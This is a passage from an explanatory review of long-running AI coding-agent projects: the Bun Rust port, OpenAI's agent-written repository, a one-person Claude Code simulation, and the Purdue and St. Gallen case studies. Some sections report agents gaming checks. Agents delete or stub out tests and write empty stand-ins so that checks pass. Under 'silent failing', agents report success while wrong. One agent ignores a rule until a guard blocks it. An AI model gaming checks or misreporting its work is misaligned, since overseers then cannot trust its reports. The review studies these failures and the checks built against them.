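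The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port. The Linux run included more than 60,000 tests, with about 1.4 million individual checks. Agents sometimes make a failing test "pass" by deleting it, so he confirmed that the tests were running and reported that nobody had removed or skipped any.

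Both builds could run for so long because agents nearly always had a next task. A compiler error or a failing test gives an agent something specific to fix, and when it disappears, that is evidence that the fix worked. This evidence comes from outside the session, so it doesn't depend on how the agent understood the task. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted by Gergely, thinks Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. According to Gergely, anyone repeating the port would need an extremely strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

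Sumner was such an engineer. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output himself. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the workflow that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Many new projects have no older program to copy, and the Purdue project described later had to build its own checks.

### What the passing tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, cases where something that worked in the Zig version broke in the Rust version. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig updated a list of files inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig ran the update every time. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of release builds, which removed the update too. As a result, live reloading worked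 in the developers' debug builds but broke in release builds for some React projects.

Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. In the code that stores file names, an agent had set a temporary size of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. The placeholder lowered the maximum number of long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Those projects also hit an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

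A failing test didn't always mean the new code was worse. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old parser ran out of stack space, a type of working memory. The Rust parser needed less stack space and could read the file, so it failed the test.

The port also fixed problems in the old version. In Sumner's measurements, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory after building the same small project 2,000 times, while the new one was using 609 MB. The database company Prisma had found that when a paused machine resumed, the old version treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error. A Prisma engineer told Sumner that the Rust version handled this, and the memory leaks Prisma had also seen, "perfectly".

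Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy.

### Critics of the port

The day after Sumner's post, Andrew Kelley (2026) argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could not show that a million lines of unreviewed Rust worked correctly. Kelley created Zig, had long criticised Bun's code and writes with open hostility towards Sumner, but the objection is a good one. Sumner's post contains a partial answer. The Rust compiler rules out many of the memory bugs that the tests had missed, and two agents reviewed each change. Whether the code was "unreviewed" depends on whether review by agents counts. Sumner says he read a lot of it himself, though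 that is still far from all of it. The 19 regressions show that the test suite did have gaps.

Kelley also disputed some of the benefits. Sumner wrote that before the port, his team had been fuzzing Bun (feeding it random inputs to provoke crashes) around the clock. Kelley said the team had told him they did no fuzzing. He also argued that Bun could have become smaller without leaving Zig. Sumner credits the port with cutting 6.8 MB on Linux and attributes further savings to separate engineering work. *Представлены Buz и Cruller*, an article on the Russian-language news site OpenNET, describes a fork of Bun called Cruller that stayed with Zig and shrank from 88 MB to 73 MB. But Cruller leaves out major features such as the package manager, so it is weak evidence for Kelley's argument about size.

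Sumner had announced the stable release for 7 July, but *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) did not come out until 20 August. Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written shortly before the release, lists a series of missed dates. Bun 1.4.1 later fixed 202 issues, and Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, counts 166 fixes in that version. Neither total separates errors in the port from older bugs, so the true number of regressions may be well above 19.

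### Maintainability and security

Tests of a program's behaviour cannot show whether people will be able to maintain it. Sumner says the new code feels familiar to his team because it follows the old code so closely. For the same reason, the port would have preserved many of the design problems Kelley saw in the original. OpenNET reports that the developer of Buz, another fork that continues in Zig, considers about 600,000 lines of Bun's old code impossible to clean up by hand. He opposes using AI but plans to use it for the cleanup, and he won't accept code from human contributors until the cleanup is done.

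Piirainen is concerned about how the Bun project now works. In the month before he wrote, an automated account named robobun made about 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. More than 5,000 pull requests were open. Sumner wrote that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". This may be sustainable if agents understand the code well enough to keep fixing it. Chris Lattner (2026), an experienced compiler engineer, reviewed the code of Carlini's project in *The Claude C Compiler*. According to Willison's summary, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over the writing of code.

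Security needs separate checks because an attacker looks for inputs that the tests don't include. The changelog *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 reachable security issues that the project patched in the week of the merge. Some may have been in the Zig version too, since a faithful port also copies flaws. By July, Anthropic's own tool had done 11 rounds of security review on Bun, and the team was fuzzing all of Bun's parsers. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude prepared and people reviewed.

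About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks on memory. Piirainen sees the number of these blocks as a sign that the port did not deliver the safety used to justify it. Sumner points out that most are a single line, often a call to a C library, and that the Zig code had no such marking. He also accepted that Rust would not catch everything, and says in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, a report on the merge, that leaks from holding references too long are still the team's responsibility.

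### The silent-failure objection

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026), software trainer Jason Gorman argues that people who report successful long runs have often failed without knowing it. In what he calls "silent failing", an agent gets something wrong, reports success and carries on, so later work builds on the error. He recommends checking such projects with mutation testing, which means deliberately introducing small faults, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, the tests would probably miss the same fault in an agent's work. Gorman says there is no corroborated evidence that anyone has achieved reliable autonomy over long runs, and he lists the C compiler among the projects that "didn't work".

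That verdict is too harsh for a compiler that can build a working Linux kernel, but the programs it miscompiled fit his description very well. Carlini's list of defects includes projects that would not compile, which a user notices at once, but omits programs that compile and then give wrong answers. It took random testing to find those. The trouble with new features near the end also fits Gorman's prediction that errors build up.

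Gorman does not discuss Bun, where the evidence is more mixed. The agents wrote the empty stand-ins to get past a check without doing the work, and it took a person to notice them. Neither the reviewers nor the test suite caught the temporary size of 64. Yet 19 known regressions in about a million lines, or one per 53,000, is a small number for such widely used software, even if the real figure is several times higher. Failures also kept falling during the port rather than accumulating, because each stage had a check that the agents had not written.

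The Bun port is weak evidence against Gorman's claim about autonomy, though, because Sumner watched the agents closely and changed their instructions whenever they went wrong. Carlini intervened less in the coding but kept redesigning the tests. Gorman's claim is also about reliability, meaning how often such a run succeeds, and neither Sumner nor Carlini reported a second attempt with the same model.

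## Repositories organised as memory for agents

The agents that built the C compiler and ported Bun could compare their work with existing programs. Agents building a new product have no such program to consult, so they need another source for what the software should do and how its parts should fit together. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that kept this information in the repository and had agents write all of it, along with the code.

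### A product with no hand-written code

The team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025. OpenAI's agent Codex, then running GPT-5, set up the project from a few templates and wrote the first AGENTS.md. From then on Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the team's internal tools. Five months later the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the resulting desktop application.

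*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes the ban on typing code as a forcing function. Engineers who could not fix a problem by hand had to improve the harness. When Codex failed at a task, they asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex add it. For example, the team gave each change its own running copy of the app, with its own logs and performance measurements. An agent could then handle a request such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the startup time.

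Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. This is a guess, since nobody wrote a second version by hand to compare. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a later podcast interview, he recalls that for the first month and a half he worked ten times more slowly than he would have alone.

The published figures for the team's output conflict. Lopopolo's post gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and in the interview he put the rate at 5 to 10 a day in January 2026, after the release of GPT-5.2. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a software vendor's write-up of another interview, reports that the rate rose from 3.5 to 70 per engineer per week. The starting figure must be wrong, because 1,500 pull requests in about 22 weeks is 68 a week, or between 10 and 23 per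 engineer, depending on whether the team is counted as seven people or three. That is consistent with 3.5 a day but far more than 3.5 a week. If the later figure of 70 a week is right, output per engineer rose about fourfold, not twentyfold. Neither rate measures the quality of the changes.

### From one large file to a map

At first the team tried to put everything agents needed to know into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context that the task and the code needed. It marked so much as important that agents could not tell which constraints mattered, and they imitated whatever code was nearby. Engineers stopped maintaining it, and agents had no way to tell the outdated rules from the current ones. The file's length also made it hard to check automatically whether it was complete and up to date.

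The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of documents. Suppose an agent has to change the first screen a new user sees. AGENTS.md points it to an index of product specifications, which leads to a file called new-user-onboarding.md. The agent may also open the guide to frontend code and the description of the database. It loads the documents on security or reliability only if the task calls for them. The database description is in a folder named "generated", so a program presumably produces it from the database itself, which would keep it from going out of date the way the skill count did.

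Plans are in the repository too. A small change gets a throwaway plan, but for complex work the agent writes an execution plan, records its progress and decisions in it, and commits it with the code. The repository keeps together active plans, completed plans and a list of known technical debt (shortcuts that will need repair later). In Anthropic's setup, the next session learned what to do next from a progress file. An agent can also use a completed plan months later to learn why an earlier agent chose a particular design, if the earlier agent recorded its reasons accurately.

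Lopopolo justifies all this writing by arguing that information an agent can't reach while it runs might as well not exist. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, the agent has no more information about it than someone hired three months later. The team therefore wrote down what it learned from many small events. In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo describes an alert caused by a network call with no timeout, which meant the program could wait forever for a reply. He would ask Codex to add the timeout and, in the same message, to update the reliability document to require one for every network call.

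One interviewer objected that a rule written after a single incident then applies everywhere and permanently, including to cases nobody had considered. Lopopolo answered that the team's prompts allow agents to push back, giving the example of an agent declining a reviewer's comment. This helps when an agent notices that a rule doesn't fit, but does little about a rule that fits badly and is easy to follow.

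### Error messages with repair instructions

Documents alone did not keep the code coherent, so the team also had Codex write custom lint checks. The code for each part of the business, such as app settings, is divided into a fixed series of layers, from basic data types to the user interface. Dependencies between layers may go in only one direction, and a check fails if an agent breaks this rule.

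The checks were the team's own, so the engineers were also able to put repair instructions in the error messages. An error message uses context only when an agent has just broken the rule, whereas a line in AGENTS.md uses context in every session.

Other checks cover log formats, naming and maximum file size. Automated checks on the server also test whether the documents are correctly linked, correctly structured and up to date. When a written rule kept failing, the team turned it into a check. The team deliberately left some choices to the agents. For instance, agents must validate data where it enters the system, but they may choose which library to use.

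According to Lopopolo, the repository consists of about 500 separate packages, far more than a team of seven would normally want, because each engineer directs many agents that would otherwise interfere with one another's work. The team also had to speed up its builds for GPT-5.3, which could run commands in the background and was less likely than GPT-5.2 to wait for a slow build. It went through several build systems in a week until a build took less than a minute. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, had been able to drop a safeguard when they moved to a new model.

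### Fridays spent cleaning up

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. Suppose one agent writes its own function for retrying a failed request instead of using the shared one. The next agent finds both and may copy either. Each copy of the poor version makes it look more like the project's normal practice, so it spreads without anybody deciding to adopt it.

At first the engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop" by hand. The agents' output kept growing but the time for cleanup did not, so the team gave this up as unworkable.

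They then wrote down a set of "golden principles", rules mechanical enough for an agent to apply. For example, agents should prefer shared utilities to home-made helpers and must not guess at the shape of data. On a regular schedule, background agents search the code for departures from the principles, update a document that records quality grades for each part of the product, and open small pull requests with repairs. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they then merge automatically. A separate "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

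According to Tessl, a person approved or rejected each repair the clean-up proposed, and the next run took those verdicts into account. Lopopolo told Latent Space that agents also read the whole team's session logs every day to find where an agent had lacked information. The team adds the lessons to the repository, usually by extending one of about six existing skills instead of creating a new one.

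It is hard to tell how well this works. Lopopolo does not say how many repairs were made, how many turned out to be wrong, or how much poor code remained. A minute is enough to judge a small mechanical change, but not whether the principle behind it is sound. The problem had not gone away at OpenAI by November 2026. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by Brian Yang, whose colleagues built the ChatGPT advertising product with Codex and no human-written code. Yang named slop and unsafe actions by agents as ways such projects fail.

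The scheduled agents also do nothing to keep the engineers informed. Lopopolo admits he has often lost track of the state of the code. A teammate once replaced the tool that let Codex control the app, and Lopopolo used the new one without knowing it had changed. The team meets for 45 minutes every day to share what has changed. People review most code only after it has merged, though a person still starts each release and approves a basic test of the app before the release goes out. Reviewing code after it merges is easier to accept for a desktop app than for a service where every merge reaches customers at once.

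### One developer and 26,000 lines of guidance

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a similar system that grew up around a one-person project. Vasilopoulos, who trained mainly as a chemist, used Claude Code to build a multiplayer simulation in C#, working part-time for 70 days. Over 283 sessions, the agents wrote 108,256 lines of code. They also wrote most of the guidance, at his direction, and he sorted it by when an agent needs to see it.

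| Part | Files | Lines | When an agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 1 | about 660 | in every session |
| Specialist agents | 19 | about 9,300 | when a task falls in the specialist's area |
| Specifications | 34 | about 16,250 | when an agent searches for them |

Together these amount to about one line of guidance for every four lines of code (24.2%). The total includes a search program of about 1,600 lines that agents use to find the right specification.

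For the first ten days, the only guidance was a constitution of about 100 lines. Between days 11 and 30, Vasilopoulos added the first specifications and the first two specialists, one for network synchronisation and one for converting between coordinate systems, the areas where debugging sessions failed most often. The search program and most of the other specialists followed between days 31 and 57. His rule was to write down anything he had explained twice. If a long debugging session got nowhere, he found it quicker to create a specialist and start again.

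The constitution ended up more than six times as long as OpenAI's map and more than three times as long as Anthropic recommends. It includes a table that assigns work to specialists according to the files involved. For example, a change to network code goes to the network specialist before it is made and to a code reviewer afterwards.

A specialist is an agent that starts with its own long instruction file. The one for networking has 915 lines, and about 65% of them are facts about the project. OpenAI's team preferred to let agents look up such facts, but Vasilopoulos found, without measuring the difference, that agents made more mistakes in the most error-prone areas when they had to search.

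### Two prevented failures, a gap and a hard bug

Vasilopoulos presents four cases in which the guidance mattered. Only two of them show it preventing a failure.

The simulation saves permanent data, such as a player's gold, to disk and keeps temporary data in memory. If code writes to the wrong place, a temporary bonus can become permanent or a reward can vanish on restart. A 283-line specification explains which data goes where. Agents consulted it in 74 sessions, and later built five features that touch saved data without causing any save-related bugs.

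The other prevented failure resembled an earlier bug in the in-game shop. The shop sent all its network messages by a fast method that sometimes loses them, so some players were left with a shop window that would not close. Sending everything by a reliable method fixed this but used too much bandwidth, because the cursor's position changes 60 times a second. Vasilopoulos worked out by hand which messages needed which method and had the answer written up in 126 lines. When an agent built the next feature of this kind, a selection dial, it chose the right methods at the first attempt.

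In the third case, an agent searched for documentation on how defeated enemies drop items and found none. It read about ten source files and wrote a specification before anyone changed the code. The benefit came from noticing that a document was missing, and there is no evidence of what would have gone wrong otherwise.

In the last case, the bug had already occurred. Every player's machine has to compute the same "random" result for each shot, but the results began to differ after a change to how the machines synchronised their clocks. One debugging session filled the context window five times and included 84 edits. After Vasilopoulos had narrowed the problem down, the network specialist found three faults that five earlier attempts had missed, and recommended leaving time out of the calculation. Using a shared count of shots instead solved the problem.

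The paper includes an extract from the specification for this random-number system. The formula in the extract uses the shot count and no clock, but under the requirements listed below it, agents must still use synchronised time. The full specification may explain why, or the requirement may be left over from before the repair.

Outdated documents caused most of the system's own failures. On at least two occasions, an agent followed an outdated specification and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. One agent connected the damage calculation to fields the project no longer used. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the fault. Vasilopoulos spent one to two hours a week keeping the documents current, and added a hook that warns the agent at the start of a session if source files have changed but their specification has not.

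### No version without the documents

Neither project has a comparison group. Lopopolo and Vasilopoulos each designed the system they judge, and Lopopolo's employer sells the agent. Vasilopoulos acknowledges the problem and claims no causal effect, but still concludes that such guidance "can substantially improve" consistency. He chose the four cases to illustrate different uses, so they don't show how often the guidance helped. The selection dial might have worked the first time without the guidance, since the agent building it could have copied the corrected shop code. Vasilopoulos was also learning as he went, and may have given better instructions by the fourth week than in the first.

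The save system is the stronger evidence, because agents had many chances over 74 sessions to write data to the wrong place. But the paper doesn't report how often they did so before the specification existed.

Engineers at Meta (2026) had agents document unwritten knowledge about the company's data pipelines, which increased the number of context files from 5 to 59. In a preliminary test on only six tasks, agents with the files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens than agents without them. This supports the idea that such files reduce searching, but it doesn't show that the agents' answers were correct. The engineers also concluded that outdated context is worse than none.

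Both main projects started from an empty repository and were still young when they were described. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without a similar investment, and he does not know whether the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

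## Twelve weeks of turning failures into checks at Purdue

When agents at OpenAI kept breaking a written rule, Lopopolo's team turned the rule into a check. James Davis, who studies software engineering at Purdue University in Indiana, did this hundreds of times on his own project and kept notes on why. For twelve weeks in the first half of 2026, he directed Claude as it built a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities, and he read almost none of the code.

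Davis and four co-authors published the case in July 2026 and called the theory they drew from it "cheap code, costly judgment". In August, *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) followed the same system, by then named DocAble, to about its twentieth week.

### A deadline and 18,662 commits

New federal rules require US public universities to make their digital material accessible. A blind student's screen reader can't describe a chart, for instance, unless the file includes a description. Davis began with a tool that went through PowerPoint slides and queried an OpenAI model about the figures and equations. He then extended it to Word, Excel and PDF files and put it on a website with user accounts.

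Users at several institutions soon found documents that passed the standard accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning. Davis had been using those checkers to validate the output, but they ignored many of the requirements about meaning in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). He replaced them with his own validation based on the guidelines. When the government postponed its deadline by a year, he spent May and June on the architecture and the tests.

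Davis recorded the twelve weeks in 88 field notes, written as he worked, and a repository with 18,662 commits and 420,000 lines of production code. The commits averaged 222 a day, far more than one person could review. Davis set the goals, the acceptance criteria and the direction of the architecture. If a change caused no visible failure, he accepted it without reading it.

Davis put the cost at about $60,000, of which $50,000 was his own salary. Cloud hosting cost $6,000, the AI services that the product calls cost $2,000, and Claude subscriptions cost $2,000. The Claude figure is hard to compare with the $165,000 for the Bun port, because Davis paid a flat monthly price and Sumner counted every token at API prices. Davis used up two to four of Anthropic's largest individual subscriptions every week. The finished system can process a set of slides in about a minute for about a dollar.

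### From auditing agents to a catalogue of components

Davis wanted the parts of the system to stay separate. He might, for example, forbid the code that reads PowerPoint files from calling the code that manages user accounts. At first he wrote such rules into instructions for a group of agents, the "audit crew", which read through the repository looking for violations.

This worked less well as the code grew. Once the repository no longer fit in an agent's context window, Davis divided it into zones and had the agents audit each one separately. The audits were expensive, and an agent could reach a different verdict when it looked at the same code again. Meanwhile, the boundaries between components continued to erode.

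Davis concluded that better auditors would not solve the problem. The system had an architecture, but no file described it in a form that a program could use. He had the zones written up as a typed catalogue, a list in which every entry has the same fixed fields. Each zone's entry lists its folders, the kind of boundary around it and the checks that apply. An ordinary program can use the catalogue to look up a file's zone, list the other components the file calls and report any call that crosses a forbidden boundary. The program gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run.

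At first, the audit crew used the catalogue to decide where to look. Programs that used the catalogue then took over the agents' work, zone by zone.

A catalogue can go out of date. Davis and colleagues report that the share of the implementation missing from the system's models fell from 56% to 7.89% over nine stages of modelling. Checks derived from the models caught six cases of one known type of mismatch between model and code, and that type did not reappear while agents built the next 56 features. Other types may have appeared, since the result covers only mismatches that a program can recognise.

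### Telling agents the rules before they start

In the second episode, agents broke rules that nobody had told them about. Davis used one agent, the orchestrator, to divide up the work and send each task to another agent with a written brief. The brief did not include the lint checks, conventions and component boundaries that applied to the files the second agent had to change. That agent made a plausible edit, failed a check, repaired the edit and tried again.

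The agents eventually succeeded, but they wasted time and tokens. The order of the checks made this worse. Quick checks ran at each commit, slower ones before a merge and the strictest before deployment, so by the time a late check failed, the agent had lost much of the context in which it had written the code.

All the rules were already in the repository, spread across the catalogue, the lint checks, the repair guides and the project's conventions. Davis built a mechanism that takes the list of files a task is expected to change, finds the rules that govern those files, and inserts them into the brief before the agent starts. An agent changing how the system reads tables in PDF files would get the rules for that code and none of the rules for the website.

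Davis's method uses some context in every task, unlike the repair instructions in OpenAI's error messages, but it can prevent a failed attempt. The two work well together because the inserted rules are still prose, which an agent may ignore. The method also depends on guessing correctly which files the task will touch. If the agent edits another file, it won't have that file's rules.

The July paper has no figures for how many failed attempts this prevented. The closest thing to a test was a later two-week trial in which Davis and colleagues randomly gave some agents explicit instructions for using the project's models of the system and gave others none. The agents with instructions used fewer tokens, fewer turns and less time, and the difference was larger for the weaker language model, Sonnet. But every agent had access to the models of the system, so the trial tested only the instructions.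 The preliminary report gives no effect sizes and does not compare the quality of the work.

### Preventing a failure or detecting it

The two episodes show the difference between a control and an architectural change, which recurs throughout the case. A control, in Davis's terms, detects a failure after an agent has made it or steers the agent away from it, while an architectural change makes the failure impossible.

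If a function takes a slide number and an image number, both plain whole numbers, an agent can easily pass them in the wrong order. A test may catch the mistake if somebody has written one for that case. If slide numbers and image numbers have separate types, code that swaps them won't compile. Davis took a similar approach across the project, having agents introduce a system of types and adding a lint check for code that relied too heavily on plain numbers and text.

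As the lint check shows, prevention often needs support from detection. A typed design protects only the code that uses it, and agents can write code that bypasses it. The authors sorted such mixed cases by their main function. Of the 88 field notes, 72 contain a lesson about engineering. Of those 72, 35 concern controls, 20 concern architecture, and the rest deal with topics such as cost and the agents' abilities.

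A design that makes a mistake impossible also removes the need for a check, which would have to run on every later change and which somebody would have to keep correct. These counts do not capture that benefit. Similarly, deleting the skill count from the README removes the need for a rule about it.

### The loop from failure to check

The theory describes a repeating process. Agents work fast, so they quickly run into whatever is ambiguous or unprotected in the project. A person decides whether each failure is local or structural. An agent repairs local failures, which are isolated mistakes. A structural failure is a sign that the project lacks an abstraction or safeguard, so the person changes the design or adds a check. Davis calls this step governance conversion. Later agents have fewer ways to go wrong, and the project can absorb more of their work.

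If one agent gives a chart the wrong description, for example, the failure is probably local. If three agents each write their own code to go through the objects on a slide, and all three miss images inside groups, the project most likely needs shared code for that job. A lint check could require agents to use it.

The loop does not end, because as the checks improve, the engineer takes on larger tasks or runs more agents at once, which exposes failures that the existing checks do not cover.

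In the theory, speed is also the reason to prefer code checks to prose rules. If agents follow a written rule in 99.9% of commits and make 222 commits a day, they will break it every four or five days, or about 19 times in twelve weeks. At the same rate of compliance, a team making ten commits a day could go months before anybody broke the rule. Davis kept many prose rules, such as templates for task briefs, but backed them with checks that do not depend on the model.

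Agents were worst at the middle step, deciding what new check or design a failure called for. At first Claude did not suggest any, and it began to offer plausible ones only after the repository had accumulated examples. Davis and colleagues later packaged the process as a skill, with a hook that regularly prompts the agent to look for missing models and checks. With the skill, the agent reliably proposed small improvements but seldom a major one. When an agent failed at a task, Davis made a habit of asking whether he had divided up or described the task badly before blaming the model. There is no way to tell from this case how often that was the problem.

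### Controls known in advance and controls found through failure

Organisations usually turn known obligations, such as laws or security policies, into controls before the work starts. Davis did this too. He knew that documents had to meet WCAG and that the system had to preserve all their content and record what it changed. He also used standard lint tools from the beginning.

The July paper argues that such controls were necessary but not sufficient, because many of the failures that mattered could not be foreseen. Nobody had written a rule against documents that pass an accessibility checker but lose their meaning, until users told Davis about the problem. He also had to watch his agents fail before he learned that they needed to know the constraints on each file.

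A more experienced team might have foreseen some of this. Clear boundaries between components are a standard recommendation, and managers normally tell new employees which rules apply to a task.

Two later projects give a partial test. Davis began them, systems of 50,000 and 36,000 lines, with the lessons from the first project already in place, and reports that early progress was faster. New kinds of failure still appeared as the projects and their tools developed, so he kept adding controls. This fits his claim that a project needs both sorts of control. But he gives no figures for the faster start, and the new projects were about an eighth and a twelfth the size of the first. He also had months of practice at directing agents by then, which would have helped even without the old checks.

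### What accumulated

By the end of the twelve weeks, the authors could list 41 representative mechanisms in ten families, five that govern the agents and five that govern the product.

| Family | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on instruction documents | turn project rules for agents into enforceable ones | a lint check that caps CLAUDE.md |
| Context and task assignment | decide what an agent knows when it starts | the constraints inserted into briefs |
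| Observation of agents | show what agents and deployments are doing | a register of agents |
| Sharing of the machine | ration resources among agents | queues for tests and builds |
| Gates for new work | apply stricter checks at each stage | a check before each commit |
| Approved structures | give agents one sanctioned way to do a job | shared code for going through a document |
| Validation | check accessibility and file integrity | the WCAG rule engine |
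| Program analysis | enforce technical rules and expected behaviour | lint checks, tests, fuzzing |
| Records of origin | log what changed and why | a stamp from each component that alters a document |
| Limits on repairs | restrict repairs to a fixed list | a closed set of permitted actions |

Many of the mechanisms overlap. When a failure got past one, Davis usually added another beside it. The largest group of overlapping mechanisms had 14 and dealt with frequent failures between the orchestrator and the agents it directed.

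All this supporting material came to 1.16 million lines, or 2.75 times the production code.

| Supporting material | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and other checks that run the program | 405,000 | 35% |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 | 21% |
| Lint checks and other checks that only read the code | 238,000 | 20% |
| Tooling | 162,000 | 14% |
| Infrastructure for running agents | 110,000 | 9% |

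The checks that only read the code include 577 analyses written for this project. The tests include more than 13,000 C# test methods, about 1,500 Python test files and 90 fuzzing programs. More than 300 tests are property-based, meaning they generate many inputs and check that a general statement, such as "the repaired file has as many pages as the original", holds for all of them.

The documentation alone amounts to about 59 lines for every 100 lines of production code. Vasilopoulos had about 24, though that count may not include the same kinds of file.

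### The price of reliability or another system to maintain

If checks replace a person who reads the code, 2.75 lines of supporting code for each line of product code may be reasonable. Agents wrote the supporting code, so it took far less effort than writing it by hand. Agents also made large improvements practical. Davis had them convert the whole web interface, about 100,000 lines, to TypeScript in two days. He saw no defects afterwards, although the only evidence is the project's own checks.

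Research on other projects supports the largest item in the table, the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models worked through 280 chains of successive requests. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new feature passed all its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so testing just the latest request would have missed the problem. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) finds that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of test failures that later agents inherit and almost never repair. When agents had kept the earlier tests passing, their code was not measurably worse to build on than human developers' code. Both results are good reasons to keep old tests and run them on every change, but they are little help in judging whether a project needs 577 custom analyses or a quarter of a million lines of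 documentation.

Checks also make each change more expensive. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair pull requests that broke project rules, with or without feedback from a program that checks the rules. With the checker, the average cost per change rose from $0.18 to $0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from $0.06 to $0.17 for Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 for Fable 5.1. Still, Sonnet with the checker cost less than a fifth as much as Fable without it, so a project whose checks let it use a cheaper model may save money overall.

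Upkeep is harder to estimate. Lint checks and documents need correcting as the code changes, and Davis designed many of his defences around the mistakes of the models he was using. Some of the 14 overlapping mechanisms may become useless with a newer model, as Anthropic's context resets did. A project then needs a way to retire old rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) examines this problem in another repository.

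According to Davis and colleagues, DocAble's supporting material grew from 0.85 times the size of the product after the prototype to a peak of 3.68 times during the hardening work, then settled at about 3. By week 20 the system had about 540,000 lines of production code and 1.6 million lines of support. Compared with the July figures, that is 120,000 more lines of product and 440,000 more of support, or nearly four lines of support for each new line of product. The two papers may count different files, because the July ratio was 2.75 at about the time the later paper reports its peak of 3.68. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the project had finished building its safeguards.

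The ratio alone doesn't show whether this was worthwhile. A line count doesn't measure the hours or tokens spent on upkeep, and neither paper reports how many of the 577 analyses had ever caught a real fault, how often they raised false alarms, or what happened to the defect rate when Davis switched some of them off. The August paper does report that 208 commits combined a repair with a lint check meant to stop the same fault from returning, so many of the checks were responses to real failures. Its theory also holds that a model or check is worth having only if it saves more effort than it takes to build and maintain, and that its returns should fall when it starts to conflict with other parts of the system.

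### Four predictions

The July paper sets out predictions that other researchers could test.

The first is that faster development should reveal a structural failure in fewer calendar days. Researchers could use the histories of fast and slow projects to measure the time between the first instance of a failure and the design change that ended it. Measured in days, this is too easy to confirm, because a project with ten times as many commits will meet most problems sooner whatever its methods. Counting commits would be more informative.

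The second prediction is that as agents speed up, more defects should get through in projects that rely on human review, but not in those that rely on code checks. The authors suggest testing this with controlled experiments. It is the most useful of the four predictions because it could turn out to be wrong. Code checks might also fail more often at high speed, for example if agents learn to satisfy them without doing the work, as some of Sumner's agents did with their empty stand-ins.

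Third, teams that turn failures into checks should be able to keep up their speed, while teams that depend on inspection should slow down as the same failures return. Davis found that the benefits of checks tended to compound in his own project, though with setbacks.

The last prediction is that structural failures should persist, even with the same agents, if an engineer can only ask another team for a patch. Davis could change any part of his system on the day he noticed a problem. In a large company, one group may see the failure, another may own the code, and a third may run the checks.

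All four face the same difficulty, because the theory defines a structural failure as one that somebody interprets as a missing abstraction or safeguard. If researchers identify structural failures by whether they led to a new check, the link between failure and check will hold by definition. To avoid this, they would need people to classify the failures without knowing what the project did next.

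### A second case in St. Gallen

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a similar project at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. Weber used Claude to build a system that proposes grades for written exams, and she wrote none of the code herself. The system is small, with about 9,000 lines of code and 804 tests.

On the fifth day Weber introduced a rule that every change should go through a pull request, and the agent ignored it that same day. Only 5 of the day's 39 code commits had the required specification, and eight user interface changes had no test. A guard then blocked the agent from writing to the main branch, and afterwards 26 of 27 code changes had a test and 22 had a specification. This fits Davis's distrust of rules that exist only in prose, though the comparison covers one developer over a short period and Weber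 was also refining her process.

The case also shows the kind of human judgment that is scarce according to the theory. Weber had proposed moving the scoring rules into one shared module, but the agent advised against it as over-engineering. She took the advice, so each screen kept its own copy of the rules. That afternoon the agent added a second grading scheme, the copies stopped matching, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results without any error message. By night the rules were in one module, as she had first proposed.

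Weber and colleagues consider their observations consistent with each of the Purdue predictions, but they note that the two cases are not methodologically independent, since both used Claude and started from an empty repository. They also revised their paper after the Purdue study appeared, which makes it easier to see that study's pattern in their own incidents. In both projects, users found a defect that the automatic checks had missed. The defect in St. Gallen made edits to one exam show up in another, even though several hundred tests had passed.

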